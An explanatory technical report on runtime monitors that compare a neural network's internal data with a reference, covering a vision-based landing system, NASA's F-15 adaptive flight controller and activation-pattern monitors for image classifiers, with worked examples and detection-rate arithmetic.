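# Runtime monitors that check a neural network's internal data against a reference

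## What an internal monitor reads and what it compares against

A runtime monitor watches another component while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Safety engineers have used monitors for a long time, and with conventional software they usually have a specification to check against. Neural networks often lack a complete specification because they learn from examples to do tasks, such as finding a runway in a camera image, for which nobody can fully specify a correct answer. Tests on held-out examples give an average error rate, but they do not show whether the network is right about the current input.

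An internal monitor reads data from inside a neural network and compares them with a reference, whereas many other monitors check only the network's inputs and outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) identify three monitoring targets in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposed machine-learning guidance: the network's input, its output, and the internal features that connect them. They judge that methods for monitoring the internal features lag behind those for inputs and outputs.

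### A network of three neurons

A neural network performs a series of simple calculations in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, very often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations form a vector.

Take a network whose task is to report the gap between two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂. It has two neurons in the middle:

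h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and one output neuron that adds them, y = h₁ + h₂. The weights are all 1 or −1. Readings of 3 and 1 produce the activations (2, 0) and the output 2. Readings of 1 and 3 also produce the output 2, but by way of the activations (0, 2). The network has reached the same answer by two routes, and only the middle layer shows which one it took.

A monitor can read three sorts of data from such a network: activations, weights and gradients. Activations change with every input, and reading them takes little extra computation because the network computes them anyway. Weights stay fixed after training unless the network keeps learning in service, so in a fixed network a changed weight is evidence of damage or tampering. A gradient measures how much one quantity changes per small change in another. At readings of 3 and 1, for example, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises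 the output by 0.1, so the gradient is 1. At readings of 1 and 3, the same change lowers the output by 0.1, so the gradient is −1. Computing gradients requires an extra calculation backwards through the network, which a deployed system does not normally perform.

### From activations to an alarm

Every internal monitor extracts data from the network, summarises them, compares the summary with a reference, and then acts on the result.

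Valentin and colleagues' landing monitor shows the steps at a realistic size. It checks a network that locates four points on a runway during the approach. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch. For one image, the monitor extracts 256 vectors of 384 numbers, close to 100,000 activations. It then breaks the vectors down into recurring patterns from a dictionary of 512 and records only which patterns are present. A simple classifier compares 34 of these on/off entries with what it learned from examples, and scores whether the network has detected enough of the features that matter for finding a runway. If it has not, the system can discard the prediction.

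Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, give that last step to a separate controller, which uses application-specific rules to work out a "safe output" from the network's output and the monitor's verdict. A correct alarm achieves little if the controller has nothing safe to fall back on. For example, an aircraft on final approach can discard a position estimate only if it has another source of position.

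The reference in the comparison step comes in four kinds:

- A mathematical model gives equations or bounds that the internal values should obey.
- Rules state conditions on the values, for example that whenever one neuron exceeds a threshold the output must be positive.
- A trusted copy is a version of the network that the operator knows to be the intended one, and the monitor uses it to recompute or compare the same values.
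- Recordings hold values from earlier behaviour, usually from training, as ranges, as on/off patterns, or as labelled examples from which a small classifier (a probe) learns.

Monitors in machine vision often use recordings of the values a network computed in training as their reference. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), explains why. A monitor can check behaviour directly against a precise specification, but nobody can derive one for vision from first principles. The labelled training data serve as the specification instead, and the monitor can only check indirectly, by looking for values far from the recorded ones. Any gap in the data is also a gap in the reference. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) distinguishes monitors that learn from past successes and failures from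 monitors that look for inconsistencies in the inputs, outputs or activations as they arise. Examples of failure are often hard to find, and much of the literature assumes that the engineer has none when building the monitor.

### Tight coupling and the black-box alternative

"Tightly coupled" appears to have no standard definition for monitors of this kind. Here it describes a monitor built for one particular network. The monitor reads values at chosen points inside that network, and its reference is valid only for that network's weights.

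Part of this dependence affects any monitor whose job is to catch errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside D_f and on no other. A second network with different weights makes different mistakes, so it has a different scope and needs a different perfect monitor. Reading internals adds a further tie, because after retraining the same neuron may respond to something else altogether. The old recordings then go stale, which is one of the engineering costs of coupling.

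Both approaches appear in the guidance of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for people who build and regulate safety-critical systems. Its working group on autonomous systems wrote a set of assurance objectives, each with examples of how a developer might meet it. The wording discussed here is from the 2022 edition. A later version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, appeared in 2024.

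Objective ARC1-5 is for the surrounding system to tolerate incorrect outputs. The Club reasons that even the best learned computation probably has an error density orders of magnitude above that of traditional safety-critical software. Its simplest remedy is a validity checker, which is conventional software that examines the output and, if it finds an error, has the computation run again, either on an adjusted input or, where the computation has a random element, on the same one. This black-box monitor needs no access to activations, and in principle it still works if the network is changed. The check is difficult to write because making it strict enough to catch errors can also make it reject correct outputs.

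The Club offers two other arrangements under the same objective, and neither of these reads the network's internal data either. One runs several different computations in parallel and takes a vote, which works poorly if they share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. The other pairs the network with a conventional program that is always safe but performs worse, and a switch chooses between them.

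ARC1-3 concerns faults and failures inside the computation. Conventional software guards against these with measures such as exception handling and watchdog timers. For neural networks, the Club suggests tracking intermediate values and comparing them with expectations, which developers can form by analysing intermediate values and their associated results during training. This is an internal monitor that uses values recorded during training as its reference. The Club also describes anomaly detection on intermediate values as a protection against random bit flips in hardware, and warns that faults in graphics processors often corrupt data and produce wrong outputs with no obvious sign of trouble.

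The Safety Critical Systems Club offers its examples only to show that a developer could meet part of an objective, and it does not yet consider the objectives proven in use.

### Three things an alarm can mean

An alarm can mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the computation is faulty, or that the output is wrong. The Club gives each of these its own objective, with ARC1-2 covering inputs inconsistent with the training data. Each can occur without the others, although an unfamiliar input or a faulty computation makes a wrong output more likely.

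A monitor that checks ranges can raise an alarm when the network's output is correct, as the three-neuron network shows. Suppose that in every training example x₁ was equal to x₂ or larger by up to 5. The recorded range is then 0 to 5 for h₁ and only 0 for h₂. If x₁ is now 1 and x₂ is 3, h₂ rises to 2 and the monitor raises an alarm. The input is unfamiliar, but the output of 2 is correct.

Suppose instead that a memory error changes the weight on x₂ in the first neuron from −1 to 0. Ordinary readings of 3 and 1 then produce h₁ = 3 and an output of 3, when the correct output is 2. The range monitor raises no alarm because 3 lies within the recorded range. Comparison with a trusted copy would have exposed the fault at once. With readings of 3 and 0, the damaged network still returns the correct answer, so a fault does not always make the output wrong.

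Real networks produce many wrong outputs even when the input is familiar and the computation runs correctly. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, an image classifier running without faults misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on.

The same researchers measured how many of a classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They could simulate such a detector because they knew which images came from the ordinary test set and which they had brought in from outside. In 18 of the experiments, the outside images showed kinds of object for which the classifier had no category. The median share of errors caught in those experiments was below 93%. This figure depends on the mix of images. Every outside image counts as an error in this setting, so the detector would miss a larger share of the errors if fewer images came from outside. Results were worse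 when the researchers used blurred, brightened or adversarially altered images.

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and reject inputs that the network classifies correctly. Brightening the test images by a factor of 2 lowered one classifier's accuracy from about 94% to about 80%. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

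Internal monitors are especially prone to this ambiguity, because activations depend on both the input and the network. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out that an alarm based on internal features does not distinguish an out-of-distribution input (one unlike the training data) from a normal input that the network misread. They would reserve the name "out-of-distribution monitor" for methods that examine only the input and its accompanying data. They call methods that read activations or outputs "out-of-model-scope" monitors, and want researchers to judge these by whether the network's answer was correct. That rule is sensible for monitors meant to stop wrong outputs, but it suits tampering monitors less well, because an operator would want to know about an altered weight before it did any harm.

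The intended meaning of an alarm also affects what belongs in the reference. If an alarm should mean that the output is wrong, activations recorded during the network's mistakes should not be in the reference as examples of normal behaviour. Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training examples before building a monitor that draws boxes around recorded activations. This step takes almost no extra work. Averaged over 54 test scenarios, it raised the share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of alarms that were right stayed at about 0.68.

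### Measuring a monitor

The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of erroneous cases on which the monitor raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases on which it raises one. The guidance of the Safety Critical Systems Club reverses the usual sense of "false positive", using it for an inconsistent input that the check classifies as consistent, which this report calls a missed case.

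Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose two erroneous cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches one of the two errors with no false alarms. A threshold of 0.3 catches both errors but also raises a false alarm on one of the three acceptable cases.

AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen erroneous case scores above a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the erroneous case scores higher in five of the six such pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. The landing monitor of Valentin and colleagues reached 0.96 on an artificial dataset. That is a good ranking, but it does not give the number of false alarms a crew would face at the system's chosen threshold.

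The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how rare errors are. If one in 1,000 of a million inputs is erroneous, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 900 of the 1,000 errors and raises 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 acceptable inputs. Only about 8% of the 10,890 alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Whether 8% is tolerable depends on what the system does after an alarm. Eleven false alarms for each correct one may be fine if the system repeats a calculation, but would not be if it aborts a landing.

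Small errors in setting the threshold matter for the same reason. If the false alarm rate in the example turned out to be 2% instead of 1%, the share of correct alarms would drop to about 4%. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares monitors that read a language model's internal values with monitors that read its text. It reports detection rates at thresholds meant to produce false alarm rates of 1% and 5%, along with the actual false alarm rates on the test data, because these can differ from the intended rates.

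Kaakai and Raffi's architecture allows for internal data, but the monitor they had ready was a black-box one. It checked the brightness and blur of weld photographs before a Renault quality-control network classified them. An independent French testing body tried it on 11,000 images. The monitor detected between 90% and 100% of the degraded images, depending on the type of degradation, and between 68% and 79% of its alarms were correct. The testers counted an alarm as correct if the image was noticeably degraded, whether or not the network had misjudged the weld, so the figures measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, not wrong outputs. In a factory where degraded photographs are rarer than in the test set, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

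## Monitoring NASA's F-15 neural flight controller

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System research programme gave a modified F-15 a neural network that kept learning during flight. The network was meant to keep the aircraft flyable after damage that engineers could not specify in advance, such as a jammed control surface. Its weights changed from second to second, so a monitor could not simply compare them with a trusted copy.

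The programme flew two kinds of network. The first was a Dynamic Cell Structure network, a map of nodes that grows and rearranges itself to match its data. A flight controller uses figures for how strongly the aircraft responds to, for example, a deflected aileron. A pre-trained network supplied these figures from wind-tunnel data, another algorithm estimated the actual figures in flight, and the Dynamic Cell Structure network learned the differences. The magazine Tech Briefs describes an early stage in which the pre-trained network flew in a passive mode. SpaceNews reported on the team's assessment of the Dynamic Cell Structure network and the estimation algorithm.

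The second generation used sigma-pi networks, which multiply inputs and output a weighted sum of the products. In 2006, NASA let the network learn in real time while the flight control system injected failures, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe one of these failures, a simulated frozen stabilator (a horizontal tail surface that moves as a whole), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Burken, Hanson and colleagues cover later flights with an improved design in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

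The monitors that read the network's learning state appear to have run only in simulators. In flight, the team relied on simpler monitors that checked the aircraft's motion and the network's commands.

### The reference model

When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model converts the movement into the roll, pitch and yaw rates that an aircraft that handles well would have. The controller then inverts a model of the real aircraft to calculate the control surface positions that should produce the desired accelerations. This aircraft model is imperfect, and damage to the aircraft makes it less accurate, so the actual rates differ from the prescribed ones. Ordinary feedback corrects part of the difference, and the network learns to correct the rest.

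Suppose the pilot's command calls for a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second and a damaged aircraft manages 8. The gap of 2 drives the weights, which keep changing until the network's extra command makes up the difference. Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the network's output U and its learning rule as

U = WᵀB

W′ = −G(Z·B + L·|Z|·W)

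where W holds the weights, B holds the products of the inputs, and a prime marks a rate of change over time. The learning signal Z combines the gap, its accumulated total and its rate of change. G sets the speed of learning, and the term with L helps to contain the growth of the weights.

The reference model prescribes how the aircraft should move, but it does not give the correct weights. Tests before take-off cannot establish them either, because they examine only the weights the network has before it adapts in flight. Two aircraft could take off with identical software, reach the same speed, altitude and stick position, and still send different commands to their control surfaces because a canard (a small surface ahead of the wing) had jammed on one of them ten minutes earlier. Engineers would have to test every possible history of conditions as well as every condition. In *Monitoring techniques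 for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) argue that nobody can list all of these, and that abrupt changes are likely to produce learning behaviour that no test has shown. They consider continual monitoring the most promising way to validate such a system. Recorded activations can serve for years as the reference for a network with fixed weights, but for this controller they could become outdated within one flight.

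### A stability argument with one weight

A Lyapunov function calculates a number from the state of a system. The number is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, and it never rises as the system runs. If engineers can find such a function, they know that a system that starts near the desired state will stay near it.

A network with one weight is enough to show the argument. Let e be the actual rate minus the prescribed rate, f a known signal such as the pilot's command, and w the weight. The network contributes w·f. Some ideal weight w* would exactly cancel the error in the aircraft model. Then

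e′ = −a·e + (w − w*)·f

w′ = −g·e·f

where a is the strength of the ordinary feedback and g the learning rate, both positive. Now take

V = e²/2 + (w − w*)²/(2g)

If w* is constant, V changes at the rate

V′ = e·e′ + (w − w*)·w′/g = −a·e² + (w − w*)·e·f − (w − w*)·e·f = −a·e²

The form of the learning rule makes the last two terms cancel. V never rises, so its starting value limits both the gap and the error in the weight. Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, also derive the learning rules for this family of controllers from a Lyapunov analysis.

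For example, let a = 2, g = 4 and f = 1, with everything at zero until damage moves w* to 1. V then jumps to 1/8. Since e²/2 cannot exceed V, the gap can never exceed 0.5. It peaks at about 0.27 after 0.6 seconds and then decays toward zero.

A monitor cannot calculate V in flight because w* depends on the damage and is unknown. It can measure one part of V, e²/2, but that part can rise even when the network is learning correctly. In the example, e²/2 climbs from 0 to about 0.04 in the first 0.6 seconds while V falls. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the gap grew would raise a false alarm at the start of every successful adaptation.

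A gap of zero does not prove that the weight is right, either. If f is zero, w′ is also zero, so the network learns nothing while the pilot holds the stick still. In a NASA simulation by Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, a canard failure became apparent and the network began adapting only after a series of stick movements in alternating directions.

### When the argument fails

The derivation assumes that w* is constant. If the damage worsens or the aircraft's behaviour changes with speed, V′ gains the term −(w − w*)·w*′/g, which can be larger than a·e² and make V rise. This is a serious limitation for an aircraft. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, applies the stability proofs to learning from fixed data and uses online monitors for data that change over time.

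It also assumes that some weight cancels the error exactly. If an error d is left over whatever the weight, V′ becomes −a·e² + e·d, which is positive for small gaps with the same sign as d. The weight can then keep creeping. The L term in the flown controller works against this, but weakens the guarantee. In the one-weight example it makes

V′ = −a·e² − L·|e|·w·(w − w*)

so V can rise while the weight lies between 0 and w* and the gap is smaller than L·w*²/(4a). The proof that Larson and colleagues cite for the flown design accordingly guarantees only that the gap and the weights stay bounded. A bounded gap may still be far too large for the pilot.

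Control surfaces can also reach the end of their travel, and then no setting of the network's weights helps. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, simulated a right stabilator locked at +8 degrees. The controller could not handle this failure alone or with the sigma-pi network, but it could handle it with either of two other network designs. All the versions coped when the stabilator was locked at −4 degrees.

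### Stability monitors in the simulator

*An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, by Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues at West Virginia University, replaces the unknown V with four "Lyapunov-like" functions that a monitor can calculate for the Dynamic Cell Structure network. The network's nodes should be arranged like the training data, so comparing distances inside the network with distances in the data measures how well the network has learned the data. High values mean that it has not yet adapted to the data.

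The researchers tested the monitors on one of the system's five networks, in simulated runs of about 10 seconds at 20 frames per second. In one run, the left stabilator jammed at +3 degrees at frame 100. The monitors' readings had shown no marked spikes before then, but they spiked in that frame. The readings fell close to zero within about 50 more frames (2.5 seconds), and the researchers take this to mean that the network had adapted to the failure. In a second run, the aircraft lost half of its right aileron. The readings again spiked at frame 100 but took longer to settle.

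The detection was fast, but two failures and a few seconds of normal flight are too little data to establish a false alarm rate. The monitors detected damage to the aircraft while the network was learning as intended. The spike is a sign that a controller should not rely on the network's output yet. A network that was failing to learn would initially produce the same spike, so the monitor could distinguish the two cases only by waiting to see whether the values came down.

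Yerramalla's dissertation describes a method that predicts from the size of a disturbance how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state. A monitor could use this prediction as a deadline. In *Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems* (2006), Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues looked for diverging learning by combining several Lyapunov-like functions into a single degree of belief that learning is stable. They combined the functions using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for pooling partial evidence. They report that the system detected divergence in experiments on data from an adaptive flight controller.

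The dissertation treats stability as a "heuristic" measure of correctness, and the later paper treats it as a "heuristic" measure of reliability. This caution is justified because a network can settle on a wrong answer, for instance when a faulty sensor gives it consistent but false readings.

### A boundary around normal flight

The novelty detector of Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues examines the data from which the network is about to learn. It uses a method called support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere around a set of recorded points. If the sphere has centre c and radius R, the detector accepts a new point z when

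‖z − c‖² ≤ R²

A plain sphere fits badly if the recordings form two separate clusters, because it also includes the empty space between them. The researchers therefore measured similarity with a Gaussian function, exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which falls off quickly with distance and lets the boundary follow the shape of the data. The method needs no examples of failure, but someone has to choose how far outside the recordings a point may lie.

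The recordings contained 800 points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight, each with four sensor readings and three of the differences the network was to learn. In both failure runs, the highest novelty scores came after frame 100, and they were higher for the damaged aileron than for the jammed stabilator. Finding the boundary is slow with many points. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) made the method practical in real time by splitting the problem up, which reduced the computation from order n³ to order n^(3/2)·log n for n points.

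The detector is meant to keep abnormal data away from the network, but the network has to learn from damage, which produces abnormal data. Liu, Cukic and colleagues therefore filter out brief disturbances as transients and treat lasting or severe ones as failures to which the network must adapt. This causes some delay, because it may take time to tell whether a disturbance is transient.

### Error bars on the network's output

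*A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, describes a tool that computes an error bar for the output of the sigma-pi network. The tool treats the weights as uncertain. It uses the training data so far to estimate which weights are plausible, then calculates a band that should contain the true value with 95% probability. For example, if a single weight w has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is multiplied by f = 2, the output w·f has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the 95% band extends about 0.39 on either side. The calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution.

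They ran three simulations, each with a pilot command at 1.5 seconds. In the first, with an undamaged aircraft, the band widened a little while the network adapted, then narrowed. In the second, a control surface jammed at 1.5 seconds and the band became much wider. In the third, the surface jammed at an angle that brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and the output oscillated widely inside a very wide band. Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern with their canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75: the band was narrow before the failure, wide just after it, and much narrower again by the time of the pilot's later commands.

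Neither paper sets a band width at which the system should stop using the network, or checks how often the true value fell inside the band. The results show that the band widens when it should, but they don't establish a detection rate.

Liu's dissertation defines a "validity index" for each output of the Dynamic Cell Structure network. The index drops where the network has seen little data or has learned badly. The index also suits a version of the controller that collects data in a buffer and trains on them together. Liu, Cukic and colleagues found their stability monitors ineffective for that version because they had designed the monitors to catch rapid changes from one data point to the next.

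### The monitors on the aircraft

Napolitano and colleagues designed a simulated safety monitor for the second-generation controller. For each of roll, pitch and yaw, it tracked the sum of the network's weights, the sum of their updates and the network's outputs. It also tracked the differences between prescribed and actual rates. The researchers found that none of these signals was redundant. In one simulated failure, the check on the outputs detected a problem that the sum of the weights missed, and in another the reverse happened.

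They dropped the weights anyway and kept only six signals, the three gaps and the three outputs, to make the monitor simpler and easier to validate. They judged that abnormal situations would show up in these signals. They accepted that more signals could shorten detection time, but argued that tighter tuning could do the same, though with more false alarms. In a test with the right stabilator locked 4 degrees from its trim position, the simplified monitor raised its flag 0.125 seconds after the roll gap passed its limit. The delay occurs because the monitor, by design, waits for several violations in a row before it disengages the network.

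The network on the aircraft ran on a single computer with no backup. Larson and colleagues worried most about a "hardover", a false command that rapidly drives a control surface to an extreme and holds it there. Their first monitor disengaged the network when the aircraft's motion exceeded set limits. When the team inserted a pitch-up hardover, the monitor triggered at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor never triggered because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

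The team then added a "floating limiter" to the flight control computers. In the version Napolitano and colleagues describe, a window follows the signal at a limited speed. The signal can move freely inside the window, but the limiter immediately clamps it at the edge, and the system returns to conventional control if the signal stays there. In the same pitch-up test, the limiter held the load to about 2.3 g. The limiter needs no access to the network's weights, so it works the same way whatever the network has learned.

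## On/off neuron patterns recorded from training data

Unlike the F-15's network, an image classifier usually keeps the same weights in service, so a monitor can use recorded activations as its reference. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) built a simple monitor of this kind. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and recorded, for each class, which neurons in a late layer were on. The monitor warns when a new image produces a pattern that is not on record.

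The monitor checks late layers because neurons there tend to respond to high-level features, such as parts of objects, rather than edges or colours. In one example, the network classifies a scooter as a car. The scooter activates a combination of features that no car in the training data activated, so the monitor warns that the decision may be unreliable.

A classifier can assign a high probability to one of its classes even when the input belongs to none of them, so low probabilities alone are not enough to warn of unfamiliar inputs. In the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a probability of 0.95 or more to one of the digits.

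### From activations to patterns

The monitor turns each activation v into a single bit:

p(v) = 1 if v > 0, and 0 otherwise

On/off patterns suit networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, because each neuron then outputs either a positive value or zero. In the three-neuron network that measures the gap between two readings, readings of 3 and 1 produce the activations (2, 0), which give the pattern 10. Readings of 1 and 3 produce 01, and equal readings produce 00.

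The pattern doesn't record how strongly a neuron responds. Readings of 300 and 100 also produce the pattern 10, and so does the damaged network whose first activation is 3 when it should be 2. A pattern monitor would miss that fault, just as a range monitor did.

The algorithm starts with an empty record for each class. It then adds the pattern of every correctly classified training image to the record for that image's class. When the network later assigns a new image to a class, the monitor looks up the new image's pattern in that class's record.

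A monitor that accepts only the recorded patterns is too strict. A layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and the training data produce only a tiny fraction of them. An ordinary image may produce a new pattern just because a single unimportant neuron switched on.

Cheng and colleagues therefore enlarge the record using the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. Suppose the record contains only 001. Enlarging it to distance 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. Distance 2 adds 111, 100 and 010, so only 110 still triggers a warning. At distance 3, the monitor accepts every pattern.

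### Storing the patterns

Adding nearby patterns to the recorded ones makes a plain list of patterns very long. With 40 neurons, each pattern has 40 neighbours that differ from it in one neuron and 780 that differ in two, so one recorded pattern becomes 821.

The 2018 monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram instead. This is a kind of flowchart that checks whether neurons are on, always in the same order, and ends in either "on record" or "not on record". It stays small because it skips checks that don't affect the result and stores identical parts only once. A lookup checks each neuron at most once, however many patterns are on record.

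The diagram also makes it easy to enlarge the record. Starting from 001, the algorithm lets the first neuron take either value, which gives −01 (the dash stands for 0 or 1). It does the same for the second and third neurons, which gives 0−1 and 00−, and combines the three results. The combined set contains exactly the four patterns within distance 1 of 001. Repeating the step on this set gives all patterns within distance 2. The algorithm applies each step to the whole record at once, so it doesn't have to list the neighbours one by one.

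The size of the diagram depends on the order of the questions. Finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case, and engineers rely on rules of thumb. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 variables, one for each monitored neuron. Many layers in modern networks have more neurons than that.

For large layers, the monitor tracks only the neurons that matter most to the decision. A neuron's importance is measured by the gradient of the class's output score with respect to that neuron's activation. If the output layer is a plain weighted sum of the monitored layer, the gradient is the weight. For example, if the score for "stop sign" is 0.9h₁ − 0.7h₂ + 0.01h₃, the monitor should keep h₁ and h₂ but can ignore h₃. Ignored neurons may take any value, so monitoring fewer neurons makes the record coarser.

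### Choosing how coarse the record should be

The monitor raises a warning for almost every new image if the record is too fine, and for hardly any if it is too coarse. The researchers choose the distance using labelled validation images that the network did not see in training, increasing it step by step until an unrecorded pattern is reasonably likely to come with a wrong decision.

The monitor was tested on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons and then ten outputs. The monitor read the 40-neuron layer. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images.

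| Distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors caught (calculated) | Share of correct decisions flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and are not results from the paper. The network makes 119 errors in 10,000 images. At distance 0, the monitor flags 766 images, including 82 of the 119 errors (about 69%). At distance 2, it flags only 60 images, including 19 of the 119 errors (about 16%).

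At distance 2, 31.66% of the images the monitor flags are errors, about 27 times the 1.19% expected if it flagged images at random. But the larger distance makes the monitor miss 63 errors that it caught at distance 0. Cheng and colleagues point out that at distance 2 the monitor would give no warning 99.4% of the time in normal operation. It would also give no warning for 100 of the 119 errors.

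A post office could send 7.66% of envelopes to a human reader without much trouble, and this would catch most of the misread digits. A car that brakes at every warning needs a warning rate much closer to 0.6%, and would need another safeguard against the errors that the monitor misses.

The second network classifies 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Its last two layers before the output have 240 and 84 neurons, and it misclassified 3.27% of the validation images. The researchers built a monitor only for the stop sign, using 25% of the 84 neurons. All 84 would have fit within the limit of 200, so the selection served mainly to make the record coarser. Even so, the monitor flagged 32.92% of images at distance 0, and 10.13% of those were misclassified. At distance 3 it flagged 4.58%, and 54.54% of those were misclassified.

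These figures are not enough to calculate a detection rate, because the 3.27% appears to cover all 43 classes while the monitor covers only one. They also seem to come from few images. The paper gives no counts, but its percentages match a set of 240 images in which the monitor flagged 79 at distance 0 and 11 at distance 3. If those counts are right, the 54.54% is six errors out of eleven flagged images, and one fewer error would have lowered it to about 45%.

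Both experiments used validation images of the same kind as the training images, and the comparison of distances used the same images. The experiments show that unusual patterns often accompany errors on ordinary inputs, but neither tested an object from outside the network's classes, such as the scooter.

The paper also describes a case study on highway driving. One component detects vehicles in the camera image, another detects lanes, and a neural network then selects the car in front. The network outputs either the number of a detected vehicle or a special class meaning that there is no car in front. Cheng and colleagues say they tried the monitor on this system, but they give no table of results for it.

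*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) presents an open-source toolbox that includes the pattern monitor. It also describes a similar network for adaptive cruise control, with slots for up to ten vehicles, some of which may be empty. To demonstrate formal verification, the paper checks whether this network could ever select an empty slot. It mentions work with a proprietary version of the toolbox on a highway-driving component from Audi, but reports no monitor results for that component either.

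### What the "sure guarantee" covers

Cheng and colleagues claim a "sure guarantee" that any pattern their monitor reports as unseen really is unseen. They contrast this with statistical methods, whose claims hold only with some probability. They argue that the guarantee would make certification easier, because real roads will differ from any test set, which undermines probabilistic claims.

The claim is correct but limited. The record includes every pattern that a correctly classified training image of the class produced, and enlarging the record only adds patterns. A warning therefore means that no such image produced a pattern within the chosen distance of the new input's pattern. This stays true even if conditions change after training, because it concerns only the training data.

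A warning does not prove that the decision is wrong. At distance 2, more than two-thirds of the warnings in the digit experiment were for correct decisions. The input may also look normal to a person, because the monitor measures closeness between on/off patterns.

The absence of a warning proves even less. At distance 0, 37 of the 119 misread digits raised no warning. Each of these images produced the same pattern as some correctly classified training image of the digit the network mistook it for. No choice of distance would catch them, so the monitor would have to record more neurons or more detail about each one.

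A controller needs to know how likely the decision is to be wrong, and the monitor gives only a statistical estimate of this. Cheng and colleagues note that the 31.66% applies in operation only if the images there resemble the validation images. If the images differ, the guarantee still holds, but the error estimate that makes a warning useful may be wrong.

Other researchers have tried to prove properties of the network's decisions. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) uses on/off patterns as specifications and formally verifies that, for a given pattern, certain misclassifications cannot happen within a region of possible inputs. The patterns cover 84% of the MNIST data, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the remaining images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) observes that most work on activation patterns only learns statistical correlations, and argues that researchers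 should also verify them.

### Trials on retinal scans and a race track

*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) applied the monitor to a network that looks for signs of diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The researchers recorded patterns from a layer of 512 neurons. A few cases produced patterns that were not on record, and the network classified these cases with at least 92% confidence. The researchers conclude that confidence scores do not reveal unknown cases. This agrees with the clothing experiment, but high confidence on an unseen pattern is a fault only if the decision is wrong or poorly founded.

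For each new patient, the application also used the record to retrieve training images with similar patterns and showed them to the doctor, who could judge whether the comparison supported the network's decision. In a second project, which detected pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels, the team did not consider the monitor relevant because human operators were already checking the results.

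Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, ran a harder test on a laboratory race track, monitoring a network that steers a vehicle by marking waypoints in camera images. Small changes, such as in the light at different times of day, produced new patterns even though nothing was wrong. Adding validation data to the record did not solve the problem. Cheng considers a false alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving.

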